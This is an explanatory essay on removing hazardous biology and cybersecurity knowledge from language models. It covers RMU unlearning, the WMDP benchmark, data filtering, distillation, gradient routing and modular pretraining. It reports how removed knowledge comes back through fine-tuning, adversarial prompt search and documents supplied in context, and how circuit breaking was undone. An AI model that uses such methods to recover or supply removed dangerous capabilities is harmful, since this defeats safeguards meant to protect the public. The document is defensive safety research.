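Revoking an API key makes every copy of it useless, but nobody can revoke knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen. If a model has learned such knowledge, its developer has to remove it or control who can use the model.

Dangerous knowledge also differs from a short, random string. Knowledge useful for making a pathogen appears in many documents, in different words, and a model can infer some of it from ordinary biology. There is also no agreement on exactly what counts as dangerous knowledge, because much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same facts can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon.

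### From strings to knowledge

If nobody can verifiably remove a 32-character string from a model, that is a good reason to doubt that anyone can verify the removal of a whole field of knowledge, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the knowledge can be removed.

An auditor can rank a key among random strings, but there is no comparable baseline for testing knowledge. A model that never read a dangerous document can still answer some questions about it, by inference or by test-taking shortcuts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard set of four-choice questions about hazardous biology, where random guessing gives 25%. If a model scores 40% after unlearning, that score alone doesn't show how much hazardous biology it still knows.

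Comparing the model with a retrained reference would help, but someone must first choose which documents to leave out of the retraining, and two reasonable lists would give different references. Certified unlearning has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers only the documents in the forget set. The company could hold a valid certificate even though the model had learned much of the subject from the retained documents. Bogen and colleagues' objection to treating retraining as the gold standard matters little for random keys but is serious here. Differential privacy doesn't help much either, because its guarantee for a fact weakens with each additional record that contains it, and a scientific fact may appear in thousands of records.

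Unlike with a credential, a developer may not need to remove all of the dangerous knowledge. If a model reveals 108 bits of a 128-bit key, an attacker can guess the remaining 20. But a harmful project usually needs many pieces of knowledge, and a model that gets some of them wrong may be of little use. Suppose a project depends on ten independent questions, and the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right about 35% of the time. If its accuracy falls to 50%, the chance is about one in a thousand.

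In a real project, a user with some training can spot the model's mistakes or find missing answers elsewhere, so a model that has lost only some of the knowledge could still help. There is also no agreed score below which a model is safe. Reducing a dangerous capability may still be feasible even though removing strings is difficult, but a developer who relies on a reduction has to argue that it is large enough.

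### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used test of reductions in a model's dangerous knowledge. Its first version had 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing the most dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so experts wrote questions about related material, such as precursors or components of the hazardous knowledge.

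They also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is good evidence that the public questions are a reasonable substitute. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

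The same paper introduced the unlearning method that became RMU, which trains the model on two kinds of text, hazardous documents and ordinary text. Let h be the model's hidden state for a token in a hazardous document and g its hidden state for a token in ordinary text, both at one chosen layer. Let g₀ be the original model's hidden state for the same ordinary token. RMU minimizes the average of

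‖h − c·u‖² + α‖g − g₀‖²,

where u is a random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. The first part moves the hidden states for hazardous text toward a single meaningless point, so the later layers have little to work with. The second part keeps the hidden states for ordinary text where they were.

In the first version, called CUT, Li and colleagues calculated the direction from prompts that described the model as a novice or an expert in the subject. They reported these results for two open models. Random guessing would score 25% on every test, and MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

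| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Overall MMLU scores drop only slightly, but scores drop much more in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the removed material. A medical researcher or a security engineer would notice those losses. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

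The direction u can also change the model in ways that WMDP doesn't measure. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced the random direction with one associated with truthful answers. Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, almost as far as with a random direction, while its score on one test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. They could control other traits in a similar way, such as how positive the model's answers were. They suggest that a random direction works by adding noise that obscures the knowledge. If so, the knowledge may still be in the weights.

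### What comes back after unlearning

Early tests made the removal look durable. Li and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. However, they tested only two questions and didn't try fine-tuning the unlearned model.

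Fine-tuning is a much harder test. Xiao and colleagues also ran their held-out relearning test on WMDP questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares RMU with the combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU, which resisted relearning well on historical dates.

| | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Biology, combined method | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
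| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Cybersecurity, combined method | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

After relearning, RMU's cybersecurity score was only three points below the original, while the combined method's scores stayed close to guessing. On biology, the combined method scored 36.7% after relearning when the researchers excluded two dominant directions, and at most 26.4% when they excluded four or more. A developer would have to choose the number of directions to exclude well without knowing which attack to expect.

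A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has damaged it so badly that it can no longer answer any questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) introduces a way to detect this. TRIAGE measures how sensitive the model's predictions for a set of texts are to each weight, by averaging the squared gradient over those texts, and then calculates how much these sensitivities changed during unlearning. It does this separately for hazardous material, related material that the model should keep, and general text.

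A precise method would change the sensitivities for hazardous material far more than those for related material or general text. RMU came closest among the 12 methods tested on Llama 3.1 8B with WMDP, but it changed the sensitivities for related material nearly as much (6.04%) as those for hazardous material (7.05%). The change for general text was 0.24%. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned 11 of the unlearned models to bring the knowledge back.

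| Change during unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Three | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Mostly in hazardous and related material | Five, including RMU and NPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large in general text too | Three, including gradient ascent | 0 to 1.2 |

RMU regained 27.4 points and a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30.2. Gradient ascent looks much more resistant, but it had ruined the model's handling of general text. The methods in the first row regained nothing because they had hardly removed anything. A low recovery figure therefore means little unless the model first lost the hazardous knowledge and kept its other abilities. Xiao and colleagues' combined method passes this check, at least on MMLU, where the model scored 64 to 65%, compared with 65.1% originally. The score fell to 45.5% when they used RMU to remove biology knowledge.

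Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a change in sensitivity doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. The pattern also varied between models, so a developer can't assume that a method tested on one model will work the same way on another. RMU changed almost nothing in Qwen3-32B, and in Zephyr-7B it affected related material at least as much as hazardous material.

### Filtering the training data

A model that never reads the hazardous documents has much less hazardous knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to WMDP's biology questions. The simplest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective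 version, used for the last stage of training, used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models scored much lower on hazardous biology and showed no clear loss elsewhere. They remained substantially resistant to relearning the material even after the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards applied after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, but had no effect on the filtered models.

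The case for filtering is stronger than these step counts suggest. When someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on a few hazardous facts, the model may also recover other facts that the attacker never had. A filtered model has no such facts to recover, so the attacker has to supply them. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, and think collecting it might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

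Filtering can also be more precise than deleting whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens, much as a secret scanner replaces a key with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the file. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the result matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

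Estimates of how much fine-tuning a filtered model can withstand vary widely. *DETER* (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in, in models with up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The paper proposes also training the model against medical text during pretraining, which raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the model's training data. In another experiment, a filtered model with 254 million parameters needed 85 million tokens to match an unfiltered one on biology. The experiments used different models, filters and texts, so a developer can't use these figures to predict how much fine-tuning a commercial model would withstand.

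### What filters miss

Filtering for dangerous knowledge is harder than scanning for keys, which often have a recognizable format. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier found 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If a corpus held a million hazardous documents, a filter with that accuracy would leave 20,000 of them in and remove more than a million harmless ones.

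A model may learn a surprising amount from the text that remains after filtering. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents with only occasional scraps of French, yet the model picked up some basic French. They found that an inaccurate classifier can still work well if the developer sets it to remove more text. This also removes more useful material, so the developer has to decide how much loss to accept.

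It is also unclear whether filtering becomes easier or harder as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. But larger models learn more from each example, so the few documents a filter misses could teach them more, and they may also be better at working out missing facts from permitted ones. The largest filtered models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and were much less capable than today's leading systems, so they are poor evidence on this point.

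O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore need other training as well.

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they measured success. Outsiders can't judge the filtering from such statements, and they can't search an unpublished corpus.

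### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering comes too late for a model that has already been trained. A developer could instead make the model unlearn the knowledge and then train a new model to imitate it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether starting from a new model matters. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned these two models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A model that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

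This is strong evidence that matching outputs isn't enough to remove a capability. It also fits Rupa and Andy's finding that a model with planted secrets kept a trace of them after learning to imitate a clean model.

In practice, a developer has no clean model to distill, so Lee and colleagues used models that had unlearned Korean or certain kinds of arithmetic. They trained fresh models to match the outputs of these models, which made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as after perfect data filtering. The method needs labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, because the developer uses labels only for unlearning and can distill on unlabeled text. But the result depends on the quality of the unlearned model. Distillation helped less after RMU, which had removed arithmetic less cleanly than another method.

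Training a fresh model takes a lot of computation, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. If θ is the list of unlearned weights and N is random noise, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the size of the noise. More damage makes relearning harder but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained with perfect filtering, and used 60 to 80% of the computation.

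Those results come from small models and from subjects with clear boundaries. Hazardous biology is much harder to separate from the rest of biology than Korean is from English. On WMDP, UNDO made relearning harder for Gemma 2 2B, but the model's average MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. A longer repair, which a company could pay for, could plausibly reduce the loss, but they did not test one.

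### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Developers could also plan for removal before training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights each piece of text can change, so that a chosen part of the network learns the unwanted material and the developer can delete that part afterwards. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which works as follows:

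1. The developer sets aside a small group of weights and sorts the training text into hazardous, safe and uncertain.
2. Hazardous text passes through the whole network but changes only the set-aside weights.
3. Safe text passes through the network with the set-aside weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. Uncertain text can change any of the weights.
5. After training, the developer sets the set-aside weights to zero.

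Unlike filtering, the method can work even when some hazardous text is unlabeled. Once the set-aside weights begin to specialize, unlabeled hazardous text tends to change them more than the other weights. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the material to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After removal, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

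The method also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then took 350 steps to restore the model's original ability to predict biology text, compared with 50 steps after RMU. It took 325 steps when all biology articles were removed before training, and 350 when related subjects were removed as well. So the method resisted relearning as well as strict filtering did, while keeping more of the related knowledge, but training took about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general quality.

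In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea by training models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Removing a module gave results close to those of filtering its subject from the training data, and was harder to undo by fine-tuning than unlearning applied after training. A company could give most users a model without the virology module and let approved researchers use the full one.

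That flexibility creates a security risk, because the company keeps a complete model that someone could steal. Removal is also hard to verify. Anyone with the released weights can check that the module is missing, but this doesn't show that the other weights learned nothing about the subject.

### Knowledge supplied from outside

A model with no dangerous knowledge in its weights can still use a document that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The models trained on filtered data performed well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Models that can search the web may find such documents without the user's help.

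Users can put removed information back into the prompt, but this is hardly a problem for keys, because a user who can paste in a key already has it. A user who pastes in a scientific paper may not understand it, and a capable model could explain the paper or help apply it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model probably adds little when the information is easy to find, because the user could have searched for it directly. This argument is convincing for isolated facts but less convincing for a model that can reason about a whole project.

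A provider that keeps its weights private can filter requests and answers, or let only approved users connect the model to a database of sensitive material. Once the weights are public, users can remove those controls, and the provider has to rely on the model not having the knowledge. Li and colleagues also recommend measures outside the model, such as screening all orders for synthetic DNA. Screening is the closest counterpart to revoking a key, because it can stop an attacker who already has the knowledge.
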